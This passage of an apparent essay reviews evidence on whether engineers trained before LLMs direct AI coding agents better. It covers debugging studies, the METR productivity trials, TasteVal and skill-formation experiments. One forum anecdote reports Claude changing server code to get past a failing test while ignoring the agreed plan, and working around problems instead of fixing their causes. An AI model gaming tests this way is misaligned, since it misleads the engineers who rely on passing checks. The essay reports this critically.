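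The same reviewer complained that the juniors at work often report that something is broken without "offering up a theory" of why. In doing so, they skip the guessing step of the debugging cycle. The reviewer did praise one junior in the study for telling the agent what should have happened and asking it to find out why it hadn't. However, the researchers had shown these seniors all three faults beforehand, which made it much easier for them to see where the juniors went wrong.

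### Delegating in familiar and unfamiliar code

The two groups described similar habits when working in code they knew well. Seniors planned the change themselves, explained it to the AI in detail and delegated small pieces they could easily review. Juniors also kept the AI to small edits, and one junior avoided giving it any task they doubted they could do themselves.

Seniors and juniors differed more when working in unfamiliar code. Seniors said they used AI to understand the system before changing it, by asking for a diagram, the pros and cons of a design, or the path a request takes through the code. One preferred to ask questions that would be hard for the AI to get wrong. Juniors tended toward one of two extremes. Some handed over control, and one said they trusted Cursor more than themselves until they had learned the codebase. Others rejected everything the agent suggested or refused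 to read its long lists of changes. A few did something in between, such as using the agent to check their own suspicions.

The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the seniors were recalling how they usually work, while the researchers watched the juniors work under a time limit. Several juniors said they would have used AI less if they had had more time. Employers also influenced how much people delegated, since some banned agents and others required engineers to use them.

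No senior attempted the repair, so the study doesn't measure who debugs better, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly compare the two groups. Giving ten seniors the same application to repair would have been a simple and useful addition. The seniors credited their instincts to breaking things, reading other people's code and watching projects fail, but they had also had many more years to do these things. One senior suggested that some seniors direct AI worse than juniors who started with it, and three of the ten described themselves as not very familiar with agents.

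### Agents that debug without help

Engineers' debugging skill matters less if agents can debug code themselves. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell from 33% to 19%, which could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or fix more of them without being asked.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a team that has made Claude the first responder when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening, an engineer learned that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning and judged it safe to turn off. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the problem was gone.

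The team has also tried to record some of the knowledge that Naur thought was impossible to write down. An engineer worked through an incident with Claude, then had it turn the steps into a 617-line guide to one type of bug. Claude also logs the cause and fix of every incident and reads the log before the next investigation. One entry describes the engineer's mistake of forming a theory from a settings file before looking at the data.

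Anthropic is promoting a product here and doesn't report how often Claude's diagnoses are right. It does say that Claude sometimes gets the cause wrong at first, and that people steer its investigations and approve its repairs. The guide and the log should help most when a new fault resembles an old one, but Naur thought no set of rules could capture how to recognize such resemblances.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, another Anthropic engineer, Alex Palcuie, gives a less flattering account. Palcuie helps keep Claude running for customers and considers it superhuman at observing. On New Year's Eve 2025, Claude investigated a burst of errors and found that about 200 accounts were all sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then found thousands of similar accounts, newly created and mostly unused, and concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported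 an ordinary bug.

But Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed another kind of failure. Claude's servers cache the work they have already done on each conversation. When they lose the cache, they have to redo that work, so the number of requests doubles just as errors appear. Each time, Claude blamed a surge in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse cause and coincidence in many other situations.

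Palcuie thinks a newcomer would accept Claude's explanation, while someone who has seen the failure before would check the cache. Palcuie gained this advantage by seeing the same failure many times in the past year, and an engineer trained with AI could gain it just as quickly. In another incident, a teammate who had joined two or three months earlier gave the logs to Claude and found the fault while Palcuie was still reading them. Palcuie thinks the teammate did better because they had no habit of reading logs by hand.

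More recent tests also suggest that agents have trouble understanding code even when they can easily edit it. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested six agents on artificial programming tasks of increasing size. The agents did almost perfectly on most tasks, including edits across 200 functions, often by writing a small script. They did worse when they had to merge the common parts of two similar pieces of code and preserve every difference. Their accuracy on this task fell as the code grew longer, although the edits stayed small. They relied too much on names and had trouble with single-line differences.

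Debugging also often requires understanding a lot and changing little. One junior in the React task said that a fix needed only three lines. But the merging task wasn't a debugging test, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. On real programming problems, how much an agent read and analyzed predicted failure only slightly better than how many lines it edited (r = −0.20 against −0.16).

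### Who repairs agents' code

Records from open-source projects show who writes the repairs, but their results seem to conflict. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed agents' pull requests for 30 days after projects accepted them, and found later changes that fixed a fault in the original for 4.5% of them. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of these fixes, and people opened 27.4%.

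Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that people made 87.7% of the later modifications to lines agents had written. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) gives a similar figure for later changes to files that AI had created.

| Study | What it counted | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Fixes to a specific agent change within 30 days | 73% | 27% |
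| Rahman and colleagues | All later modifications to agents' lines | 12% | 88% |
| *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* | All later changes to files AI created | 17% | 83% |

Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later modifications fix a defect, and that the share is about the same for code written by people. The rest add features, tidy the code or adapt it to changes elsewhere. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the modifications agents made in these data were, if anything, less likely than people's to be fixes.

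Timing probably matters too. When the agent Devin modified its own code, it typically did so within three days, and in 14 of 20 sampled cases it was continuing the original work. Agents accounted for 25% of modifications to Devin's code in the first week and 14% over the whole period. Agents may often fix problems that appear soon after the code is written, while people handle more of the later ones.

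Findings also conflict on whether agents' code needs more repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, bug fixes made up 12% of later changes to AI-created files and 17% of later changes to human-created files.

These records don't show who noticed a fault or worked out its cause. If a person finds the bug, explains it and tells the agent what to change, the repair still counts as the agent's. The pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed also date from July 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better and more widely used, so they probably write a larger share of repairs now.

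Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe a drawback of letting agents repair their own work. When a programmer leaves a team, an experienced colleague who learned about their code while they were there usually takes it over. If an agent both writes and fixes the code, nobody may know it well enough to take over. Someone would then have to learn the code from scratch the first time the agent couldn't fix a fault.

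Such faults include those whose obvious explanation is wrong, like the lost cache, and those whose cause lies outside anything the agent can read. Knowledge of the task helps when an agent gets stuck. In troubled Claude Code sessions, experts reached verified success almost four times as often as novices. Other faults may never reach an agent because they trigger no alert. If security software unsubscribes a site's customers, the server records an ordinary click on a link, and few customers will ask why the newsletter stopped.

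## Which older skills have lost value, and when experience misleads

*Skill deprecation* is a fall in the practical or market value of a skill because a tool now does the work, even though an engineer may still be as good at the skill as ever. Deskilling, by contrast, means that workers have less skill or their jobs demand less of it. If every coding agent went offline for a week, an engineer with a deprecated skill would be in demand again, but one who had lost the skill would be unable to do the work.

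Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote the publisher O'Reilly's first book on the programming language TypeScript. On the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), Cherny described finding a Japanese translation in a small town in Japan and then realizing, "I don't remember TypeScript at all." Forgetting it did little harm, because by then Claude was writing all of Cherny's code.

Engineers trained before language models probably know more about writing code by hand than those trained later. That helps them direct agents only if the extra knowledge still has value.

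### Kent Beck's 90%

In April 2023 the programmer Kent Beck, known for encouraging programmers to write tests before code, tried ChatGPT after putting it off. Beck then tweeted, "The value of 90% of my skills just dropped to $0," and added that the leverage of the other 10% had gone up a thousandfold.

In *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0*, Beck explained where the figure came from, a day after making the claim. While improving sentences in a group exercise, such as by changing "would like to" to "crave", Beck realized that ChatGPT could have done it as well and probably faster. The claim began as a judgment about prose, from which Beck admitted to "extrapolating wildly". Beck didn't claim to know which skills belonged to the 90%.

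Two years later, Beck was more specific in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes. He said it had become more valuable to have a vision, set milestones toward it, and keep a design from growing too complex. His example of a skill that had lost value was knowing where to put ampersands, stars and brackets in Rust. Beck's website also lists expertise in a programming language among the skills that have lost value, and adds breaking down tasks and setting up feedback loops to those that have gained value.

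Nobody has measured the 90% or the thousandfold gain, but an example shows how faster coding can make another skill more valuable. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, eight to write the code by hand and two to decide how it should work. An engineer who writes code twice as fast saves four hours, or 40% of the total, and one who decides twice as fast saves one hour, or 10%. If an agent writes the code in half an hour, the feature takes two and a half hours. Deciding twice as fast still saves one hour, which is now 40% of the total, while writing code by hand faster no longer saves any time.

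### How far agents have replaced each skill

| Skill | What agents now do | What people still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling syntax | Nearly all of it | Reading code well enough to judge it |
| Writing routine code | Most of it | Deciding which code is worth having |
| Knowing libraries | Looking up and calling functions | Understanding a library that misbehaves |
| Testing | Writing and running tests | Choosing what to test and doubting a pass |
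| Design | Drafting designs | Rejecting a bad one |
| Deciding what to build | Offering suggestions | Most of the decision |

The evidence of lost value is clearest for recalling syntax, because some very experienced programmers no longer do it. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades and has since shipped plenty of software by directing agents. But reviewers still need to recognize syntax errors, such as a misplaced ampersand in Rust code, even if they never type the code themselves.

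Evidence on routine code comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that examined the public codebase of OpenAI's Codex agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work. No one, however skilled, could write that much by hand in a day, but the hours are the models' estimates and the contributors work for a company that makes agents.

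Knowledge of libraries, the ready-made code that programs build on, may have lost only part of its value. Remembering a function's name is much like remembering syntax, and an agent can look it up. But among the ten juniors who repaired a React application, knowing React seemed to matter more than how much they delegated. Knowing how a library behaves may stay valuable as long as engineers have to help agents deal with its failures.

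Testing has split in a similar way. Agents write tests quickly, but Willison (2026) says in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that the bottleneck has moved to testing. Data from the analytics company Faros AI suggest the same. Faros followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and found that individual gains from AI persisted into May 2026, while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu jokes that when agents do things you would immediately fire a person for, the natural response is to start a thousand more agents, which only makes sense if something catches their mistakes.

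An engineer commenting on the forum post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* in December 2025 gave a good example of the design work still left to engineers. If a user's connection drops while the server is working on a task, the screen has to catch up when the user reconnects. Claude kept proposing to update the screen immediately on reconnection, which would miss the result of the unfinished task. The engineer instead put the update in the queue behind the task. Claude wrote this into the plan correctly but left it out of the code. When a test failed, Claude changed the server to send an update after every task, and kept to that approach until the engineer told it to reread the plan.

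That was a year ago, and current agents may well get this right. The same engineer, who wrote about 1% of their code by hand, also had to choose the architecture and stop the agent from working around problems instead of fixing their causes. This is one person's account, so the evidence on design is weaker than the evidence on syntax.

In the Claude Code sessions, people still made most of the decisions about what to do. This doesn't show that they decide better than a model would, which is hard to test because people often disagree about the right answer. To test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, Anthropic looked for cases where experienced researchers agree, and scored models mainly by how well they matched the researchers. Such a test could not identify a model with better judgment than the researchers. In ordinary software, the right answer depends partly on what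 the company wants, so people keep an advantage that has little to do with intelligence.

### What happened to assembly programmers

People who expect agents to make coding skill obsolete often compare agents to compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions. John Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, an early high-level language. He writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that before 1954 almost all programmers worked in machine language or in assembly language, which spells out each small step the computer takes. Much of the older skill went into working around the hardware's limits. For example, some computers had an instruction for AND but none for OR, so programmers had to build OR from other operations.

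Many programmers disliked the idea of a machine doing their work. Backus (1976) recalled that they had begun to think of themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary mortals. In a talk transcribed in Mitchell's *Backus Priesthood* (2022), he said they welcomed simple aids that spared them drudgery but met plans to open programming to more people with "hostility and derision". He also thought they had some reason to consider it arrogant to expect a mechanical process to match their inventiveness.

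FORTRAN came out in April 1957. According to a history quoted in the forum thread *Anecdotal Fortran*, a few people at every site claimed to write better code in assembly, but most found FORTRAN simpler and efficient enough. The compiler sometimes rearranged calculations in ways its makers would not have thought of. Haldar, in *When compilers were the AI that scared programmers*, cites a 1958 survey that found FORTRAN's compiler had generated over half the code running on IBM computers.

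The assembly programmers still had their skill, and some may have been right that they could write better code than the compiler. But the skill lost value because most users didn't need code that good. It stayed valuable for a much smaller group, including the people who built compilers. None of these accounts follows individual programmers, so they can't show whether assembly experts went on to write better FORTRAN than newcomers, which would be the closest historical parallel to the claim about pre-LLM engineers.

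Comparing LLMs to the move away from assembly also has a serious flaw, because the same prompt can produce different code on each run. Fowler, quoted on the blog duncan.dev, considers the arrival of LLMs as big a change as that move, but observes that a FORTRAN function compiled a hundred times has the same bugs every time. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built things from unreliable parts.

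Haldar is right that randomness is not the main problem. Even if an agent gave the same answer to "let users export their data" every time, the request still wouldn't specify whether to include deleted clients, so the agent would have to guess. A compiler doesn't have to guess, because the language definition fixes what each statement means, and any departure from it is a compiler bug. That is why FORTRAN programmers could mostly stop reading assembly, while people who direct agents still have to check the agents' code.

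An experimental language, *Djinnlang* (2026), shows what it would take to make an LLM work like a compiler. The programmer writes only specifications, and the LLM writes both the code and a proof that the code meets them. Each specification must also come with a proof that it is unambiguous. "Sort the customers by surname" would presumably fail, because it doesn't determine which of two customers named Smith comes first. Once a specification passes, nobody needs to read the generated code, and the LLM can replace it at any time.

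The proofs take a lot of work for now. Even an unambiguous specification can be wrong, for example by stating precisely that the export should include deleted clients. If programming went this way, skill at writing and reading code would lose value, and skill at foreseeing what a system should do would become even more valuable.

### Beliefs formed on weaker models

Experience can also do harm. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Cherny replied, in a comment reproduced in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, that new colleagues and even new graduates were in a way "able to use the model most effectively". He said they had no "legacy memories" of what older models couldn't do.

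Cherny's example was a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Cherny began the old way, running the program under a measuring tool, pausing it and looking through its memory by hand. A coworker asked Claude to take a snapshot of the memory and look for objects that shouldn't still be there. Claude found the fault on the first attempt and opened a pull request with the fix.

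Cherny has an interest in praising Claude, and Anthropic's new graduates are not typical. The coworker in the story knew what to ask for, and Cherny didn't say the coworker was new. A beginner who had never heard of a memory snapshot might have told Claude only that the program was getting slow.

More importantly, the memories of weak models that Cherny describes come from practice with AI tools, not from learning to program before LLMs. An engineer who learned with ChatGPT in 2023 may have plenty of them, while a veteran who first tries an agent in late 2026 has none. Practice with AI tools is usually an advantage, but it becomes misleading when the tools change quickly. In his account, only the habit of starting with the measuring tool came from years of debugging by hand.

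Even correct conclusions from careful testing of coding agents can go out of date within weeks. In an interview published on October 17, 2025, Karpathy said that the models were "not there", called their output slop, and preferred autocomplete for most work. By late December, he thought he could be ten times as powerful if he combined the available tools properly. Willison (2026) quotes a comment from the following February in which Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since.

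Willison, who had tracked these tools closely, also listed "My ability to estimate software is broken" among the highlights of the April interview. Veterans learned how long jobs take by doing many of them by hand. If they haven't adjusted their estimates, they may turn down work that an agent could finish in an afternoon.

Some engineers hold back from using AI for reasons other than mistaken beliefs. Beck later connected his long delay in trying ChatGPT with what it would do to the value of his skills. A post quoted by Willison (2026) divides developers into people who love the craft and people who want to make something work. The difference was invisible when both groups worked the same way, but now they can choose whether to let AI write the code. The post doesn't describe the craft-lovers as older. In the Copilot trials, longer-serving developers were less likely to try the tool, but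 by late 2025 many experienced engineers had lost any such reluctance, to the point of spoiling an experiment.

### Experts' judgment of their own speed

The best evidence on whether experienced engineers can tell how much AI helps them comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers, most with over a decade's experience, worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks averaging two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude models of the time.

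The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how the tool affected completion times. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

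Knowing the code well seems to have contributed to the slowdown. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and they said the AI lacked knowledge about the project that they had never written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues caution that 16 people are too few to establish such causes.

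The trial compared each developer's work with and without AI and included no novices, so it doesn't show that experience made the developers worse at directing AI. A newcomer to the same million-line codebase might have saved time with AI and still finished long after the veteran. Experts also aren't the only ones who misjudge the tool. In the earlier web server experiment, the freelancers underestimated how much Copilot had sped them up.

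METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

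Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the speedup was. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Time was also hard to record because people did other work while their agents ran.

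A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and five that each take 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 30. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial finds no effect. One participant described avoiding tasks much like the 20-hour ones. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

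Developers may have become somewhat better at judging where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%, though the highest estimate among 57 developers is probably partly due to luck.

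Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much they gained from using AI. They averaged 12 years of programming but only seven months with coding agents. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but isn't important to the project.

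These figures may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented in the sample.

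METR's first trial weakens other evidence that experienced engineers are better at directing AI assistants, because it showed that developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. They may also be wrong about how much their experience contributes. Böckeler's list of corrections, the seniors' accounts of their instincts, and the survey in which 65 professionals credited their own expertise all rely on experts' explanations of their own success.

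### Is directing losing value too?

So far, the skills that have kept their value are the ones used to direct an agent. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether a model can do some of that directing better than people. In each of eight AI research tasks, a "Researcher", either a person or a model, decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A "Coder" agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The Researcher never saw the code, and the Coder didn't know whether the Researcher was a person or a model.

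The 24 human experts had relevant research experience, and many had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

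Each Researcher was scored on how little computing it needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to get as far as an expert got in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

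If the same happens in ordinary software work, experience in steering will lose value whether an engineer gained it before LLMs or after. This is most likely where progress is easy to measure. For example, an engineer who wants a page to load faster can time it after every change, and a model that picks the next change better than the engineer does will reach the target speed sooner.

TasteVal's tasks were of this kind, since the problem was given and scoring was quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also did not attempt the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

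The experts' submissions were no more original than the models'. An AI judge found no truly new component in the 540 final model submissions it examined or in the experts' submissions.

The models did worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. Training the same AI system twice can give slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

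## Skills lost and skills never formed

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers redesign jobs so that most workers need less skill. They do this by separating planning from execution, according to a summary in the journal International Socialism. For example, a machinist might once have worked out how to cut a part and then cut it. If a planning office works out the cuts, the employer can hire someone for less money who only knows how to run the machine. Many scholars regard the book as the foundation of labor process theory, the study of how employers organize and control work, according to *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that readers often reduce the book to the claim that capitalism steadily makes all work simpler, which Braverman himself considered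 too simple.

With coding agents, the engineer still does most of the planning while the agent does most of the execution, as the Claude Code sessions showed, so the job may still demand a lot of skill. But if engineers learned to plan and judge software by writing it, handing over the writing could eventually weaken their planning too.

Braverman wrote about the skills that jobs require. Whether people gain or keep those skills is a separate question. A machinist whose job has become simple may still be able to cut a part from a drawing, and an engineer may keep a skill that has lost its market value.

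### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

*Skill atrophy* means losing a skill because one stops practicing it. An *unformed skill* is one that a person never acquires because a tool did the work that would have taught it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers on medical training call this "never-skilling". They also describe "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a faulty skill that looks like a real one.

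Atrophy and unformed skills have opposite effects on the advantage of engineers who trained before LLMs. In the earlier example, the 2014 engineer finds five of the six planted faults and the 2024 engineer finds two. Suppose both then direct agents for ten years, and anyone whose skill atrophies ends up finding at most three.

| What working with AI does to the skill | 2014 engineer in 2036 | 2024 engineer in 2036 |
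|---|---|---|
| No harm | 5 | 5 |
| Newcomers never form it | 5 | 2 |
| People who have it lose part of it | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

If the older engineer's skills don't atrophy, they stay ahead only if newcomers never form those skills. If the older engineer's skills do atrophy, the lead shrinks to one fault when newcomers never form them and disappears when they do. The claim that pre-LLM engineers have a lasting advantage therefore depends on both newcomers failing to form the skills and older engineers keeping theirs.

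People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. An engineer who has forgotten how to trace a memory leak might recover the skill in a few days, while someone who never learned it would need much longer.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best experiment on unformed skills in programming. The 52 programmers in the study used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as loading records while still responding to the user.

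After a short warm-up without AI, the programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution if asked.

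Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read Trio code and find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because an AI or a web search can easily correct small syntax mistakes.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that worked without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). If the scores are normally distributed, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

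The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time on the second.

The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Some of these errors were mistyped names, but fixing others taught people something about Trio. For example, many Trio functions do nothing until the programmer writes the word "await" before calling them. Someone who forgets it gets a warning and has to work out why nothing happened, which an AI user whose code runs the first time never has to do.

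Of the 52 people in this study, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. At least 48 must have started programming before ChatGPT came out. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience, although the lowest level had only two people in each group.

People who had learned to program without AI therefore still learned less when they used it. An engineer who spent years debugging by hand can fail to learn a new library such as Trio if an assistant does the work, and is then in much the same position with that library as a newcomer who also delegated it. Older engineers may keep their lead in technologies they mastered before LLMs but have little or no lead in later ones.

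The experiment can't show whether newcomers fail to form more general skills, such as the habit of doubting the obvious explanation for a fault. That would take years to test. The closest evidence is Yao's finding that ordinary Codeforces users improved more slowly when their practice records showed more signs of AI use, but Yao could not observe the AI use directly.

### Six ways to use the assistant

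Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
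| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 AI users in the three low-scoring patterns averaged 33%, and the 12 in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69%. The high-scoring half therefore did about as well as the people who had no AI, and the other half did much worse.

People who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code scored lowest and took longest. This resembles the "prompting spiral" that a senior engineer saw in the React experiment. The two people with the highest average let the AI write their code, as did the four who delegated everything, but the two then asked questions until they understood it. This suggests that people can learn from code they didn't write.

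Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change an average a great deal. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or may have already known more about this kind of programming, and so might have scored well whatever they did. Anthropic accepts that the comparison doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to the patterns at random.

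People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it. Afterward, some AI users said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

### Can faster work make up for learning less?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they give it to an AI, but disputes the conclusion that AI doesn't save time. Half of the AI group retyped at least some of the generated code, which few engineers would do at work. Goedecke calculates that the other AI users were 25% faster. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the paper appeared, and Goedecke wonders whether a better one would have given people less trouble.

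A better model would probably have saved more time, but it might have reduced learning further, since people would have run into fewer errors. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less work from the person. They haven't tested this, and a recent agent can explain its code better than GPT-4o could.

Goedecke's more interesting argument is about the total amount that engineers learn:

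Total learning = learning per task × number of tasks

If an engineer learns 75% as much from each task with AI, they will learn more in total if they complete over a third more tasks. Completing twice as many would mean learning 50% more and seeing more parts of the system, though perhaps in less depth.

The people who delegated everything to the assistant didn't reach that point. Their average score was 39, compared with 67 for people without AI, so they would have needed to complete about 70% more tasks to learn as much. At the speed they worked, they could have completed at most about 30% more. The comparison is rough because a quiz score also reflects what people knew beforehand, and most participants had used a similar library. A modern agent might finish both tasks in two minutes, which would leave time for many more. But an engineer who never looks at the results may learn almost nothing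 from each task, so doing more of them wouldn't make up the difference.

Goedecke also points out that engineers are paid to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids AI to learn may be worse at the job. Goedecke suggests that engineers may need to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors take courses outside their ordinary work.

Formal study may not replace everything people used to learn while working. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, call this kind of learning incidental and give the example of a payment system whose messages sometimes fail to arrive. The existing code retries after a fixed delay. An agent changes it to wait longer after each failure, say one second, then two, then four, and to add a small random delay. The longer waits give an overloaded server time to recover, and the random delay keeps thousands of senders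 from retrying at the same moment. An engineer who had searched for the fix by hand would probably have read about both problems, but one who relies on an agent may never learn why the fix works.

Mehra and colleagues use the term "Knowledge Debt" for the growing collection of changes that an engineer doesn't understand. They have built a prototype that asks engineers about such changes and offers short lessons, but they haven't yet tested whether it helps or found a way to measure the debt.

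The experiment lasted about an hour, so how much people eventually lose is unclear. Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what they would remember a month later. They got a flat $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain Trio code for two years might go back and learn it. Shen and Tamkin also didn't compare the assistant with a helpful colleague, who can also do too much of a learner's work.

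Training with AI can also help learners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors who had learned to examine the bowel with a camera. Those who trained with AI did better in their later, independent examinations than those who trained conventionally. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and an AI that points at something on a screen may leave the learner more to do than one that writes the whole program.

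### Endoscopists on days without AI

The closest measurements of skill atrophy come from outside programming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centers in Poland. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

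In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the AI, the share was 25.3%, no higher than before its introduction.

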